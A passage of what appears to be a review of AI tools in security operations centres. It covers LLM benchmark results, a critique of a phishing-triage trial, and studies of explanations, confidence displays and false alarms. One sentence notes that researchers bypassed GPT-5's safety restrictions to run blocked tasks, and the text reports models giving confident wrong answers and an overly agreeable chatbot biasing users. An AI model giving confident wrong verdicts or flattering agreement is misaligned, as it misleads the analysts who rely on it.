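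The models' accuracy varied with the attacker's aim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered every question about reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a network for a way in, and GPT-5 answered 90%. Both scored 74% on defence evasion, in which the attacker disguises code or hides traces, up from 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51% for GPT-4o. The remaining gap matters for threat prioritisation because an intruder who hides carefully may be the one the SOC most needs to find, while reconnaissance such as port scanning is common and leaves an obvious pattern.

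In some ways the benchmark makes the models look better than they would in a real investigation. The incidents come from training platforms, and the questions tell the model what to look for, such as evidence of port scanning, whereas a real investigation starts without that guidance. The researchers also bypassed GPT-5's safety restrictions, which had blocked some of the tasks. A SOC using the ordinary product would not do this. All 25 incidents were attacks, so this part of the benchmark can't measure how often a model would mistake harmless activity for an attack.

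Better models also failed in a different way. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions and gave confident wrong answers to 19.2%, while GPT-5 gave up on 0.4% and gave confident wrong answers to 14.9%. Both rates fell, but confident wrong answers rose from about two-fifths of all failures to more than three-quarters. An analyst can see at once that a model has given up, but can only spot a wrong answer by checking it against the evidence.

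## A randomised trial of analysts triaging phishing with an AI agent

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional security analysts sort e-mails that employees had reported as suspicious. Some of the analysts had help from a Microsoft AI agent. Bono works for Microsoft and mainly wanted to measure productivity, but he also planted wrong verdicts and recorded how the analysts responded. This makes the trial rare direct evidence on over-reliance in security work, because tests of models alone can't show how often analysts catch a confident wrong answer.

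### How the trial worked

The trial used 93 real e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders found that 11 were malicious. Each analyst judged 25 of the e-mails as malicious or not malicious, one at a time, and could not change an answer afterwards. A folder for each e-mail held screenshots, the raw text, a list of links, images of the linked pages and cleaned copies of any attachments.

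Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- 52 worked without AI, on e-mails in random order.
- 56 worked through a queue that the agent had sorted, with its verdict on the screen and a short explanation in the folder.
- 59 had a queue sorted in the same way, but nobody told them that an AI system had sorted it, and they saw no verdicts.

The agent judged all 93 e-mails correctly, which left no errors to study, so Bono created some. To make a false negative, he changed a malicious e-mail's verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless message. A fake Microsoft 365 notice, for example, came with the explanation for a genuine one. He made false positives in the same way and checked that no detail in a reused explanation obviously contradicted the e-mail.

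Every queue held four malicious e-mails that the agent had flagged, 19 harmless ones that it had cleared, one harmless one that it had flagged, and one malicious one that it had cleared. The agent therefore caught four of the five attacks in each queue (80% recall), and four of its five "malicious" verdicts were right (80% precision). According to Bono, both figures are close to what Microsoft has measured on large random samples. He told the analysts who saw verdicts that "malicious" was right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" about 95%, which was true of their queues. In the sorted queues, the five flagged e-mails came first in random order, followed by the 20 cleared ones, including the missed attack.

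A correct answer earned four points on a malicious e-mail and one point on a harmless e-mail. Bono ranked the analysts on points and on speed, then multiplied the two percentile ranks. The top tenth received $85, the second tenth $70, the third tenth $55, and everyone else who made an honest effort $35.

### Where the productivity gain came from

In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute as analysts without it. This figure assumes that the agent automatically closes the e-mails it doesn't flag, which Bono calls the "resolve-benign protocol". The analysts in the trial judged all 25 e-mails, but the calculation counts only their work on the flagged ones. The figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. With 80% precision the gain is 5.0 times, and if one reported e-mail in five is malicious, instead of about one in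 eight, it falls to 3.1.

Most of the gain comes from analysts opening fewer e-mails. If 11 of 93 e-mails are malicious and the agent selects exactly those 11, each e-mail an analyst opens is 8.5 times as likely to be malicious as one chosen at random. Bono ran the same calculation on the group that didn't know about the AI, and attributed 83% of the gain to prioritisation with automatic closure and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

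His measure for the group with the agent is

True positives per minute = (agent's precision × share of correct flags the analyst confirms) ÷ average minutes per flagged e-mail

This formula omits the agent's recall. An agent that flagged only the crudest phishing and closed everything else could score just as well, or better if crude phishing took less time to confirm.

Microsoft's publicity has overstated the result. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, lists "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts" among the agent's early results. That is impossible, because the analysts without AI found 79% of the malicious e-mails, so no tool could find more than about 1.3 times as many. Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) uses the phrase "up to 550% faster", which describes a rate rather than a count. The same post announces that Microsoft will include its security agents for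 every customer with a Microsoft 365 E5 subscription, so many SOCs may encounter the claim when they get the product.

The reported 77% improvement in accuracy, measured by F1, also assumes a perfect agent. Such an agent closes every harmless e-mail, so analysts cannot raise a false alarm and their precision is 100% by construction. With an 80% agent, F1 still rises from 0.53 to 0.77. This improvement is real and comes from fewer false alarms, since analysts without AI called about a third of the harmless e-mails malicious.

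Analysts who saw verdicts also spent 53% longer on each malicious e-mail than those without AI (2.8 against 1.9) and somewhat less time on each harmless one (1.8 against 2.4), though the latter difference was not significant. These times are almost certainly in minutes, although the paper labels them as seconds. 2.8 seconds is too short to read an e-mail and its attachments, and five malicious e-mails at 2.8 minutes plus 20 harmless ones at 1.8 make 50 minutes, close to the 50.5 given for the full queue.

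### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

The error rates cover the whole queue, including the e-mails that the real product would have closed.

| E-mail and agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Verdicts shown | No AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | "Malicious" | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | "Not malicious" | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | "Malicious" | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
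| Malicious, wrongly cleared | "Not malicious" | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

A wrong "not malicious" verdict from the AI nearly tripled the rate at which analysts missed an attack. Each analyst saw only one such e-mail, so these miss rates correspond to about 26 of the 56 analysts who saw verdicts and 9 of the 52 who worked without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the 29-point difference is roughly 13 to 46 points, so the effect is very probably real but its size is uncertain.

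Bono concludes from the results on flagged e-mails that analysts don't "rubber-stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The 6-point difference on wrongly flagged e-mails has an interval of about −13 to +24 points, so a substantial effect could have gone undetected. The false flags also came from a pool of only five e-mails, which seem to have been unusually suspicious, since nearly half of the analysts without AI called them malicious too. The trial also doesn't establish that analysts defer more to "not malicious" verdicts than to "malicious" ones, because the difference between the two effects is only borderline significant.

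The order of the e-mails also weakens the comparison. Analysts who saw verdicts met the wrongly cleared attack after the five flagged e-mails, in a run of 20 that contained only one attack, while those without AI met it at a random point. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, so the order alone may have caused some of the extra misses. Error rates from the group that had the sorted queue without the verdicts could settle this, but neither the paper nor its four appendices report them. If that group missed about 17% of the wrongly cleared attacks, the verdict caused the increase, and if it missed 35%, the order caused much of it.

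### How many attacks each workflow catches

With these rates, the two-stage formula for a missed threat can use measured numbers instead of invented ones. Given 100 malicious e-mails, an agent with 80% recall flags 80 and wrongly clears 20. The figures below are calculated from the paper's table of error rates and are not results that Bono reports.

| Workflow | Caught among the 80 flagged | Caught among the 20 cleared | Total caught |
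|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without AI | 66 | 17 | 82 |
| Analysts review everything, verdicts shown | 70 | 11 | 81 |
| Automatic closure of cleared e-mails | 70 | 0 | 70 |

(The first row adds up to 82 before rounding.) Showing the verdicts leaves the total almost unchanged, because analysts catch a few more of the flagged attacks and a few fewer of the cleared ones. Automatic closure misses about 12 more of every 100 attacks than working without AI.

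In the paper's raw averages, recall falls from 79% without AI to 70% under automatic closure with an 80% agent. (The paper doesn't explain why the 79% differs from the 82% implied by the error rates.) After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates a drop of 4 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.497), and concludes that productivity rises without any loss of protection.

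That conclusion doesn't follow. A p-value of 0.497 on a 4-point drop implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8. Bono had asked whether recall would stay within 3 points of manual work, and the interval is too wide to tell. Automatic closure, by definition, misses every attack that the agent clears, so the uncertainty is about whether analysts do enough better on the flagged e-mails to make up for it. Their improvement there was not significant either.

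Adjusting for experience shrinks the loss in recall from 9 points to 4. The only effect of experience the paper describes is that analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 points higher, perhaps because junior staff handle most reported phishing. These analysts made up 31% of the group without AI and 20% of the group with verdicts, an imbalance that accounts for about one point of the adjustment. Most of the adjustment is therefore unexplained, unless another level of experience had a large effect that the paper leaves out.

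On these figures, automatic closure catches as many attacks as unaided analysts once the agent's recall reaches about 93%, and 88 in 100 with a perfect agent. The agent caught all 11 malicious e-mails in the trial, but an agent with a true recall of 80% would do the same about 9% of the time, so Microsoft's measurements on large samples are a better guide to its recall.

### Does deference justify automatic closure?

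Bono argues that the misses support automatic closure. Analysts mostly agree with a "not malicious" verdict anyway, he says, so having them read those e-mails takes time and adds very little protection.

Checking the e-mails that the agent clears takes considerable time. Suppose employees report 1,000 e-mails, of which 118 are malicious, as in Bono's sample, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It flags 118 e-mails and clears 882, including 24 malicious ones. The next table applies the trial's error rates and reading times to the cleared e-mails. The last row assumes that analysts who can't see the agent's verdict do as well as those who worked without AI.

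| Treatment of the 882 cleared e-mails | Hours of reading | Attacks found, out of 24 | Harmless e-mails called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed unread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read with "not malicious" shown | 27 | 13 | 120 |
| Read with the verdict hidden | 35 | 20 | 300 |

Reading the cleared e-mails takes most of a working week and produces many false alarms, which somebody else has to investigate. The trial's scoring penalises a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm. On that scoring, closing every cleared e-mail unread incurs 96 penalty points, compared with 164 for reading them with the verdict shown and 316 for reading them with it hidden. Automatic closure is therefore the best of the three options at that ratio, even before counting the analysts' time.

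The result depends on the four. Once a missed attack costs more than about nine false alarms, reading the cleared e-mails with the verdict shown does less harm than closing them unread. Above about 26, reading them with the verdict hidden does the least harm. A phishing e-mail that leads to a stolen password can easily cost a company more than 26 wasted investigations. This comparison leaves out reading time, which is roughly two hours per attack found. Whether that time is well spent depends on what else the analysts would do. A SOC with a backlog of unread alerts might find more attacks by spending the two hours on those.

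So deference is a weaker argument for automatic closure than Bono suggests. Analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught more than half of the attacks that automatic closure would have missed. If seeing the verdict makes analysts miss attacks, a SOC can hide it from whoever checks the cleared e-mails. A team that can't read all of them could check a random sample this way, which would also let it estimate the agent's recall on its own mail.

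The strongest case for closure comes from systems reported to miss far less. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) reports that its system cut the alerts shown to analysts in a working SOC by 61% over six months, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. If that rate holds, closure misses few attacks and saves a great deal of work. Tsegai and colleagues' agent design missed 3.1% of attack-related alerts. It sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five common designs, but the attacks it recovered justified the extra alerts.

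Their results also bear on who should check a verdict before an alert is closed, because agents that checked their own decisions introduced more errors than they corrected. One design corrected 16 decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors. Another, which wrote itself checking questions, corrected 25 and introduced 132 errors. A separate judging agent, which weighed the proposed decision against an independent challenge, corrected 31 and introduced no errors. The errors added by self-checking are another reason to keep the first verdict away from whoever reviews it.

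Microsoft's agent already resolves any alert it classifies as a false alarm and leaves the others open for an analyst, according to the product documentation. It records an explanation each time and tags the incident, so a team can find and audit the closed alerts. A preview version also handles some cloud and identity alerts, including accounts compromised by password guessing. The phishing trial provides no evidence about the agent's recall on these alerts, and missing an account that an attacker already controls may do far more harm than missing one suspicious e-mail.

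### Was it irrational to defer?

The analysts who accepted the AI's wrong "not malicious" verdict made an avoidable error, since 83% of analysts working without AI caught the same kind of e-mail. But those who accepted it knew that such verdicts were right 95% of the time, and deferring to a source that reliable can be sensible.

The scoring makes this testable. Analysts lost four points for a missed attack and one for a false alarm, so by the earlier escalation formula, F / (F + M), "malicious" was the better answer whenever the probability of an attack was above 20%.

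After a "not malicious" verdict, the probability that the e-mail is malicious is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The 20% threshold is odds of 1 to 4. To overrule the agent, an analyst needs evidence that is 4.75 times as likely to appear in a malicious e-mail as in a harmless one, because the odds must rise by a factor of 19 ÷ 4, or 4.75, to reach the threshold.

An analyst with only a general suspicion about an e-mail should have accepted the agent's verdict that it was harmless, because such a suspicion was not strong enough evidence to overrule it. Analysts without AI flagged as malicious 83% of the attacks that the agent wrongly cleared, but also 35% of the harmless e-mails that it correctly cleared, a ratio of only 2.4. Better evidence, such as a link to a fake login page, could justify overruling the agent.

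By this standard the analysts deferred slightly too little. They overruled the AI's "not malicious" verdict on 54% of the attacks and 14% of the harmless e-mails. With one attack and 19 harmless e-mails in each queue, they were right about 17% of the time when they overruled it, just short of the 20% needed to break even. Over the whole queue, accepting every verdict would have earned 35 of the 40 possible points. The analysts who saw verdicts averaged about 33, and those without AI about 29. Accepting every verdict would also have been very fast, and speed counted as much as accuracy towards their pay.

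*Leaving money on the table* (2025) found a similar result in the laboratory. Its 127 participants had to decide whether a signal was present, with and without a diagnostic aid. They used the aid less than was optimal, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable or the task was hardest.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss from following an AI system too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell which cases call for it. If we apply this loosely to Bono's trial, the analysts would have gained 2 points by always following the agent, and another 5 by recognising its two wrong verdicts. Their larger problem was identifying which verdicts to distrust, and urging them to trust the agent less would not have solved it.

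This doesn't justify the same deference in a SOC. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an e-mail falls to about 1%, and an e-mail with a 5% chance of being malicious is well above it. The analyst would then need good evidence beyond the agent's verdict before clearing the e-mail. The trial doesn't establish whether analysts would adjust to these stakes. They may have deferred because the scoring rewarded it, or out of automation bias that happened to improve their scores. An experiment with the same e-mails and verdicts but different scoring could distinguish these explanations.

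### Limits of the trial

The trial probably overstates what automatic closure loses, because the planted errors differ from real ones. The agent had correctly identified every malicious e-mail that Bono relabelled, so an AI system could recognise these attacks. The attacks it really misses are likely to be harder for people too, and unaided analysts might catch well under 83% of them. The borrowed explanations, however, could make the trial understate the loss. Bono chose them to fit the e-mail, whereas a real explanation for a wrong verdict might contain a mistake that reveals the error. The explanation was also in a separate file, and the paper doesn't report how many analysts opened it, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of verdicts than of explanations.

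Each analyst took part in a single session and saw one error of each kind, which is too short for trust to grow over months of correct verdicts or to collapse after a bad miss. The analysts also started with accurate error rates for the agent, which few SOCs could give their staff. Almost half still missed the attack that the agent had wrongly cleared, which matters for training based on warnings. Bono excluded 13 further participants who scored below 40%, and says this didn't substantially change the results.

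The trial tests a Microsoft product, and its author and all the contributors he thanks appear to be affiliated with Microsoft. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a detailed critique. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports a companion trial of a different Microsoft agent, which helps administrators manage the rules for who may log in. An independent team could resolve the main uncertainties about the phishing trial fairly cheaply by showing each analyst more wrong verdicts, using errors the agent really made, and publishing the results for all three groups.

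## Experiments on explanations, confidence scores and false alarms

Bono's phishing trial can't separate the effect of the agent's verdicts from the effect of its explanations. Several smaller experiments vary how a security tool presents its output, including which evidence it shows, how it explains a verdict and how much confidence it expresses. Many participants were students or others who don't triage alerts for a living, and the largest study to state its size had 58 participants. These experiments are more useful for suggesting how presentation changes reliance than for measuring the size of the change.

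### How an explanation can help or mislead

Ndichu and colleagues warn that unexplained outputs can lead people to trust AI too much or too little. Researchers disagree about whether explanations solve this problem. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research in which people who reviewed an AI recommendation with its explanation decided faster but could become over-reliant.

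An explanation helps when it points to something the analyst can check faster than they could redo the investigation. For example, if the explanation is that the sender's domain was registered four days ago, the analyst can look up the date in seconds and catch an error if it is wrong. An explanation such as "The message reads like routine business correspondence" gives them nothing to look up and would be just as plausible for a well-written phishing e-mail.

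What matters is how often wrong verdicts come with convincing explanations. By Bayes' rule,

Odds that the verdict is right, after a convincing explanation = odds before × P(convincing, given right) ÷ P(convincing, given wrong)

Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, and analysts find its explanations convincing for 95% of its right verdicts. If they also find them convincing for 90% of its wrong verdicts, a convincing explanation raises the chance that the verdict is right only from 90% to 90.5%. An analyst who feels much surer after reading it has gained almost no information to justify that confidence. If analysts find the explanations convincing for only 30% of wrong verdicts, a convincing one raises the chance to 96.6%. An unconvincing one lowers it to 39%, which is a good reason to investigate.

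Asking people whether they find explanations helpful can't distinguish these two cases. In a small test of the phishing detector *PiMRef* (2025), the ten people who saw its explanations rated them 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, but they might have rated a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer just as highly.

Researchers have proposed several remedies for over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which is not about security, cites earlier studies in which "counter-explanations", reasons why the AI system might be wrong, reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. A second remedy delays the recommendation until people have thought about the case themselves. A third, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Singh and colleagues used evaluative AI in their experiment.

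### ContextBuddy: evidence without a verdict

ContextBuddy is an assistant that selects the evidence most relevant to an alert. Singh and colleagues trained it to imitate simulated analysts, programs that had learned which groups of network measurements to request before classifying an alert.

They then tested it on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person assigned 12 alerts to one of six classes, such as "benign", "probing" or "brute force" (repeated password guessing), under three conditions with four alerts each:

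- In the unaided condition, they saw all the measurements.
- With one-time guidance, they saw only the measurements ContextBuddy had selected.
- With iterative guidance, they started from ContextBuddy's selection and could add or remove measurements.

Participants in every condition saw one chart of how strongly each measurement counted for or against each class, and another comparing the alert with typical past values. The "unaided" participants therefore had AI explanations too, and they reported using them almost as much as the others did (4.06 out of 5, against 4.19 with one-time guidance). The experiment compares a full set of explained evidence with a selected one, and doesn't test what happens when people have no explanation.

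Accuracy was 86.5% with one-time guidance and 65.4% in both other conditions. Each set of four alerts included one true positive, one false positive, one true negative and one false negative from the underlying detector, so accuracy can be broken down by outcome type. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

| Detector's result | Unaided | One-time guidance | Iterative guidance |
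|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly identified | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Harmless, labelled an attack | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Attack, labelled harmless | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| All alerts | 34 of 52 | 45 of 52 | 34 of 52 |

With one-time guidance, participants gave 11 more correct answers than they did unaided, seven of them on the detector's false alarms. Only one was on the missed attacks, which most people already recognised without help. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but it provides little evidence about whether ContextBuddy would help a SOC find attacks that its detector had missed.

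The false alarms also suggest how explanations can mislead. In the two sets of alerts used for the unaided and one-time conditions, the detector rated "brute force" only slightly more likely than the correct answer, "background" traffic (39% against 38%, and 40% against 33%). Yet nobody chose the correct answer when looking at all the explained evidence. Participants also rated their trust in the explanations slightly higher in that condition (5.23 out of 7, against 4.95 with one-time guidance), although a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

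One-time guidance may have helped people check the evidence, or it may just have given them better evidence to follow. Working alone, ContextBuddy classified one of the three false alarms correctly. If that alert was in one of the first two sets, about half the participants saw it with one-time guidance, and following ContextBuddy's evidence would be enough to produce roughly the seven correct answers observed. But people didn't always follow it. ContextBuddy misclassified one of the three harmless alerts that the detector had correctly cleared, and everyone who saw that alert with ContextBuddy's help still classified it correctly.

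### Why more interaction did not help

Iterative guidance was meant to combine ContextBuddy's suggestions with the person's own judgement. In discussions afterwards, participants described it as having two versions of ContextBuddy, one with all the evidence and one with only the most relevant. The versions matched on the easy alerts, which everyone answered correctly, but conflicted on the difficult ones. People who didn't know how to read network traffic then had to decide which to believe. Some followed ContextBuddy, while others trusted their own reading of the full evidence. Iterative guidance also took longer than one-time guidance, at 183 seconds per alert compared with 142.

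Two features of the study design could also explain the drop in correct answers from one-time to iterative guidance. Iterative guidance always came last in a session of 90 to 120 minutes, so participants may have been tired. It also always used the third set of alerts, which included a much harder false alarm. For that alert, the detector gave the wrong answer a probability of 56% and the right one only 13%. The alert accounts for seven of the 11 correct answers lost.

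The experiment therefore doesn't show that interaction is harmful. Experienced analysts might gain from adding evidence, because experience helps them decide which of two conflicting readings to believe. Singh and colleagues plan to test professional analysts.

### Four ways to explain a verdict

Most commercial assistants recommend an answer, so their designers have to choose how to justify it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four explanation styles in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives.

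The first style showed the AI system's confidence as a bar or colour scale. The second gave two or three sentences of reasoning. The third, a counterfactual style, described what would change the recommendation. For example, the alert would rank lower if the source address were not on a list of known threats. Some of these alerts had sliders for testing other values. The hybrid style showed a confidence bar and let the participant open the written reasoning underneath.

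| Style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The counterfactual result fits the idea that explanations help when people can test them. Participants spent the most time inspecting counterfactual explanations, about seven seconds per alert, and were more accurate with them than with written reasoning alone. They also found the work considerably harder, which matters to an analyst with hundreds of alerts to read.

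Written reasoning was the fastest to use, and Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. The persuasion account predicts this, but she gives no separate accuracy figures for novices and analysts. Her advice is also hard to reconcile with that account, because she recommends written reasoning as the main style for junior staff, with the counterfactual view as a second step.

The best style combined the two that did worst alone. People may read the reasoning more critically when they have to open it, or they may find it more useful once they know how confident the AI system is. The result could also be partly luck, since each style's accuracy is based on 96 answers from 24 people.

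The study can't show whether any style of explanation reduces over-reliance. Nobody worked without an explanation, and Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong or how often people accepted the wrong ones. People could have reached 82% accuracy by catching many errors or by agreeing with a system that made few.

Two of the other measures show less than their descriptions suggest. Rajhans measures "trust calibration" with a questionnaire about how much people trust the system, so a higher score means more trust, whether or not the system deserved it. She also counts how often people changed their initial answer after reading the explanation, and describes the hybrid style's 23% as "justified" changes, but her definition counts changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. People changed their answers about equally often with written reasoning (18%)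 and counterfactuals (19%), although accuracy differed by seven points between the two styles.

Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and she describes her design advice as preliminary because of the small sample.

### Confident wording

How sure an AI system sounds may matter as much as the reasons it gives. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 58 non-experts to work both alone and with a chatbot. Thirty-four people from varied backgrounds judged e-mails, and 24 who studied or researched cybersecurity judged network traffic. The chatbot improved performance in both tasks, with fewer false alarms on e-mails and fewer missed intrusions in the traffic.

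The chat records also showed that people accepted the chatbot's suggestions more readily when it sounded certain, whether or not it was right. This helped when the chatbot was right but made errors worse when it was wrong. After pilot studies showed that an overly agreeable chatbot biased people's decisions, the researchers had instructed the final versions to reason independently of the user.

Each person judged only three e-mails or two traffic samples with the chatbot's help. The researchers did not randomly assign a confident or cautious tone, so the chatbot may have sounded more certain about easier items or in reply to particular kinds of question. The e-mail version ran on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so its mistakes may not resemble those of current assistants.

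*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated SOC. Participants with technical backgrounds, some of them professional analysts, triaged a stream of alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. They were more likely to accept recommendations worded assertively than those worded cautiously, and some cited the tool's tone as a reason. Runs of high-confidence recommendations also moved them more quickly towards accepting whatever the tool recommended.

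After a misleading recommendation early in the session, some participants instead kept checking and overriding the tool even when it was right. Malamas and Koutras conclude that early experience can lock people into either too much trust or too little. If so, analysts in a SOC might keep underusing a tool that performs badly in its first week, even after the vendor fixes it.

This study is weak evidence for any of these effects. The paper reports neither the number of participants nor any statistical test. All participants saw the same alerts in the same order with the same system behaviour, so the alerts with assertive wording may also have been easier or more obviously malicious. Everyone also received the same early errors, so the sceptical participants may have been the ones who noticed them, or they may have been more sceptical from the start.

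### The missing comparison

To test directly whether explanations reduce over-reliance, researchers would show all participants the same AI verdicts, some right and some wrong, and give explanations to a randomly chosen half. If the explanations help people verify the verdicts, that half will accept fewer wrong ones without rejecting more right ones. If the explanations merely persuade, that half will accept more verdicts, both right and wrong.

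None of these security experiments made that comparison. ContextBuddy offered explanations but no verdict, and Rajhans gave everyone both. The results on tone come from studies that didn't assign tone at random. These results support the persuasion account more consistently than the verification account, but they are mostly observations of behaviour rather than measured error rates.

A proper test would also need far more people. In Bono's trial, 46% of analysts accepted a wrong "not malicious" verdict. If each participant saw one such verdict, an experiment would need about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 46% to 30%. Showing each person several wrong verdicts would reduce that number but could teach them to distrust the system.

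A SOC can test its own tool's explanations with fairly little effort. It can mix past verdicts that turned out to be wrong with correct ones and ask analysts to identify the wrong ones from the explanations alone. If they can't, the explanations add confidence without helping analysts catch errors.

### Confidence scores and simulated analysts

Analysts still have to turn a numerical confidence score into a decision, even if a score seems less persuasive than prose. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* claims that a badly designed confidence display greatly increases missed attacks, while a display matched to how serious each type of error is greatly reduces them. The test behind this claim used fixed rules in place of human analysts and ran them on a public set of network records. The researchers have designed a study with 40 participants but leave it for future work.

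The simulation used two classifiers, logistic regression and random forest, to estimate the probability that each record was an attack. The baseline "analyst" escalated any record at 50% or above. The "misaligned" analyst represented someone who read raw confidence scores and escalated only at 70% or above. The "aligned" analyst saw scores adjusted to match real frequencies and escalated at 1/11, or about 9%, and above. This threshold came from the formula F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a missed attack, which the researchers assumed was ten times as great.

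| Simulated analyst | Missed attacks (logistic regression) | False alarms (logistic regression) | Missed attacks (random forest) | False alarms (random forest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Misaligned, 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Aligned, 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

An analyst who escalates at 9% will naturally miss fewer attacks than one who escalates at 70%. The simulation shows how much the threshold can matter, but the claim about displays depends on its assumption that people follow these rules. Someone who sees a raw score of 60%, for example, might well escalate the alert.

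Even within the simulation, the harm from the misaligned display varies by model. With logistic regression, the display raises missed attacks by 37%. With random forest, it adds only 109 missed attacks and removes 4,353 false alarms, so the analyst using it does slightly better than the baseline on the researchers' cost measure.

As a further safeguard, the aligned version escalates any alert marked as highly uncertain, even if its score is below the threshold. But high uncertainty means a score between 45% and 55%, which is far above the 9% threshold, so the safeguard never changes a decision. The simulation therefore can't show whether warning analysts about uncertainty helps.

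Part of the proposal is still useful despite these problems. Telling an analyst that an alert has a 12% chance of being an attack, and that the SOC escalates anything above 9%, is clearer than showing the 12% alone. Only an experiment with people can show whether busy analysts would follow the threshold or still treat 12% as "probably fine".

### What frequent false alarms do to people

A low threshold produces more false alarms, which can lead to disuse, the opposite of over-reliance. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reports a 2019 experiment on how false alarms affect performance, run before security teams had chatbots. Layman and Roden recruited 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists, and analysed the results of 51.

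Participants played junior analysts reviewing "impossible travel" alarms, which are triggered when one account logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time. Some of these alarms are false, for instance because the user connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be elsewhere. Each participant decided whether to escalate each of 50 alarms, using a guide with typical travel times and advice on reading the data. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other, which left the second group seven real attacks to find.

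| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Real attacks escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were right (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were right (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Minutes for the whole task (median) | 13.4 | 18.8 |

Layman and Roden emphasise that the share of escalations that were correct fell from 80% to 33%, and suggest that fewer false alarms would make analysts much more accurate. Most of that fall is due to the higher proportion of false alarms in the second queue. The group averages imply that analysts in the first group escalated about 28% of the false alarms they saw. Analysts who escalated at the same rates in the second queue would pick five or six of the seven real attacks and about 12 of the 43 false alarms, so only about 31% of their escalations would be correct. The second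 group's 33% is close to that, and the overall share of correct decisions was almost identical in the two groups.

The second group took about 40% longer to judge the same number of alarms, which is better evidence of a real effect. Layman and Roden suggest that people put more effort into checking an unreliable system, or that they saw too few real attacks to learn what one looked like.

The experiment leaves open whether frequent false alarms make people miss attacks. The two means differed by nine percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). With seven attacks per person, a single miss lowers that person's score by 14 points. Participants also had little chance to lose trust in the system, because the session lasted about an hour and nobody told them how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

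In earlier laboratory work cited by Layman and Roden, people who were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time followed its alarms at roughly those rates. When they could not check the alarms, they tended to follow all of them or ignore all of them. Checkable evidence may therefore protect against disuse as well as over-reliance, because it lets an analyst reject one false alarm without ignoring the rest.

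The rarity of real attacks may matter more than Layman and Roden's experiment could show. Sawyer and Hancock found that people became worse at detecting malicious e-mails as those e-mails became rarer, and Layman and Roden note that the effect appeared only when 99% of the messages were harmless. Even the harder of Layman and Roden's two queues had one real attack in every seven alarms, while the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues describe had about one in 10,000.

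## How AI-written summaries and drafts alter incident reports

Most readers of an incident report can't look at the evidence themselves, unlike the people in the experiments described so far. Managers, lawyers and engineers in other teams act on the written account, so a mistake in it can change the response even when the analyst who investigated understood the attack correctly.

AI drafting is already an ordinary product feature. ServiceNow's *Summarize a security incident with Now Assist for Security Incident Response* describes a tool that summarises an incident from the fields in its record. Some practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) had begun experimenting with AI-assisted report writing.

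### What a report has to establish

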